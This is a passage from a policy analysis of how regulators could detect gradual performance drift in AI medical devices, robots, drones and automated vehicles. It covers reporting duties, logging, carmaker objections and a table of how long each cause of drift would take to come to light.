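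None of these figures is a rate of drift, because FDA's database counts reports but not uses. Fifty reports may come from a faulty device or from one that is widely used. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed reports on about 950 devices and judged the reporting system insufficient for assessing whether such devices are safe and effective.

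Gradual decline is also the problem people are least likely to report. When a detector slowly loses sensitivity, each extra missed case looks like the misses doctors already expect, and doctors will discover many of them only months later, if ever. They would need the figures for all patients to see that anything had changed.

### What robot and drone makers would have to log

A useful log for a robot would start with hours of operation for each task, which are needed to calculate how often events occur. It would then count emergency stops, dropped loads, unexpected contacts and the times a force limit or other protection activated. To trace causes, the maker would also need sensor calibration readings, changes to settings and stored rules, remote interventions, and the exact version of any cloud model used for each command. A drone's log would also include lost connections, near-collisions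 and unplanned landings.

Existing duties require much less. The Machinery Regulation's version log would not record most kinds of drift, because the software stays the same. American drone pilots operating under part 107 have ten days to report an accident that seriously injures someone or does more than $500 of damage to other people's property, but they don't have to report that a drone is passing a little closer to people each month.

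Most of this information need not leave the machine in raw form. A home robot could count hard contacts, maintain its own chart and send the maker a few numbers a day, without sending any video. Investigators will sometimes need the images from just before an accident, so the robot could keep the last minute or so and release it only with the owner's consent or under a legal order. Because the counts depend on the robot's own perception, they will omit any contact with a person that it fails to detect.

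Averages can also hide a faulty machine. If 99 robots each fail at 1% of tasks and one with a slipped camera fails at 10%, the average is 1.09%, barely above the normal rate. Yearly figures for a whole fleet should therefore include the failure rates of the worst machines as well as the mean.

Car companies object more to who might see such data. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supports the global regulation but warns that the reports it requires would expose fleet performance and the causes of faults. It adds that American courts could force companies to hand over their safety analyses in lawsuits. It complains that the draft gives "authorized entities" access to the vehicle's stored driving data without defining who they are.

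The undefined access is a flaw, but authorities can protect trade secrets while still getting the reports. Event rates per hour reveal little about how a model works. The worry about lawsuits is partly justified, since a company that expects its records to be used against it has a reason to look less hard for problems. But people injured by robots also need evidence, and a general privilege for safety data would leave them with less than they have now.

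The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also considers the reporting thresholds too low. It argues that getting a bandage at a pharmacy might count as receiving medical attention, and that a car might need towing because of minor sensor damage. This is a fair complaint about individual notifications, but minor events are the most useful for detecting drift because they are common enough to show a trend early. Makers could report them as quarterly or yearly counts and file separate reports only for serious harm.

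In the EU, the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, generally lets owners obtain the data that their connected products generate, although a maker can withhold trade secrets in exceptional cases. A warehouse could use this right to keep its own record of how often its robots drop crates. Someone who doesn't own the robot, such as a visitor knocked over by a home robot, would have to ask a court or an authority for the data.

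### Which drift would come to light, and how late

Even when yearly reporting works, it is slow to reveal a change in behavior. If an automated vehicle's rate of near-collisions doubles on 1 July, the figure for the calendar year rises by only 50%, and the authority sees that figure six months after the change at the earliest. The table assumes an automated vehicle under EU Regulation 2022/1426 and a maker that reports honestly.

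| Cause of drift | What could reveal it | Likely delay if nobody is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| New surroundings | Report of driving outside the intended conditions, or a worse yearly figure | One month in the first case, up to a year or more in the second |
| Worn sensors or joints | Maintenance problems in the yearly report | Up to a year or more |
| Accumulated memory | A worse yearly figure, with no sign of the cause | Up to a year or more |
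| Changed settings | Yearly report, if they count as tampering or misuse | Up to a year, or never |
| Changed remote-operator practice | Yearly report, but only in connection with major failures | Often never |
| Replaced cloud model | The maker's own tests, or notice from the supplier | Days if the maker tests for it, otherwise up to a year or more |

An injury shortens most of these delays to days, though the first report may describe the collision without identifying the drift behind it.

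A maker that sees daily results could notice many of the same changes within weeks. The authority would come much closer to knowing what the maker knows if it received quarterly figures and the maker had to report as soon as a chart agreed in advance raised a confirmed alarm. Even the car industry still has work to do, since Connected Automated Driving describes in-use safety assessment of automated vehicles as still conceptual.

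Oversight is weaker for robots in homes and warehouses, because their makers don't have to file yearly figures. In the United States, an agency may not learn that a robot has gradually become rougher until households have complained repeatedly or someone has been seriously injured in a warehouse.
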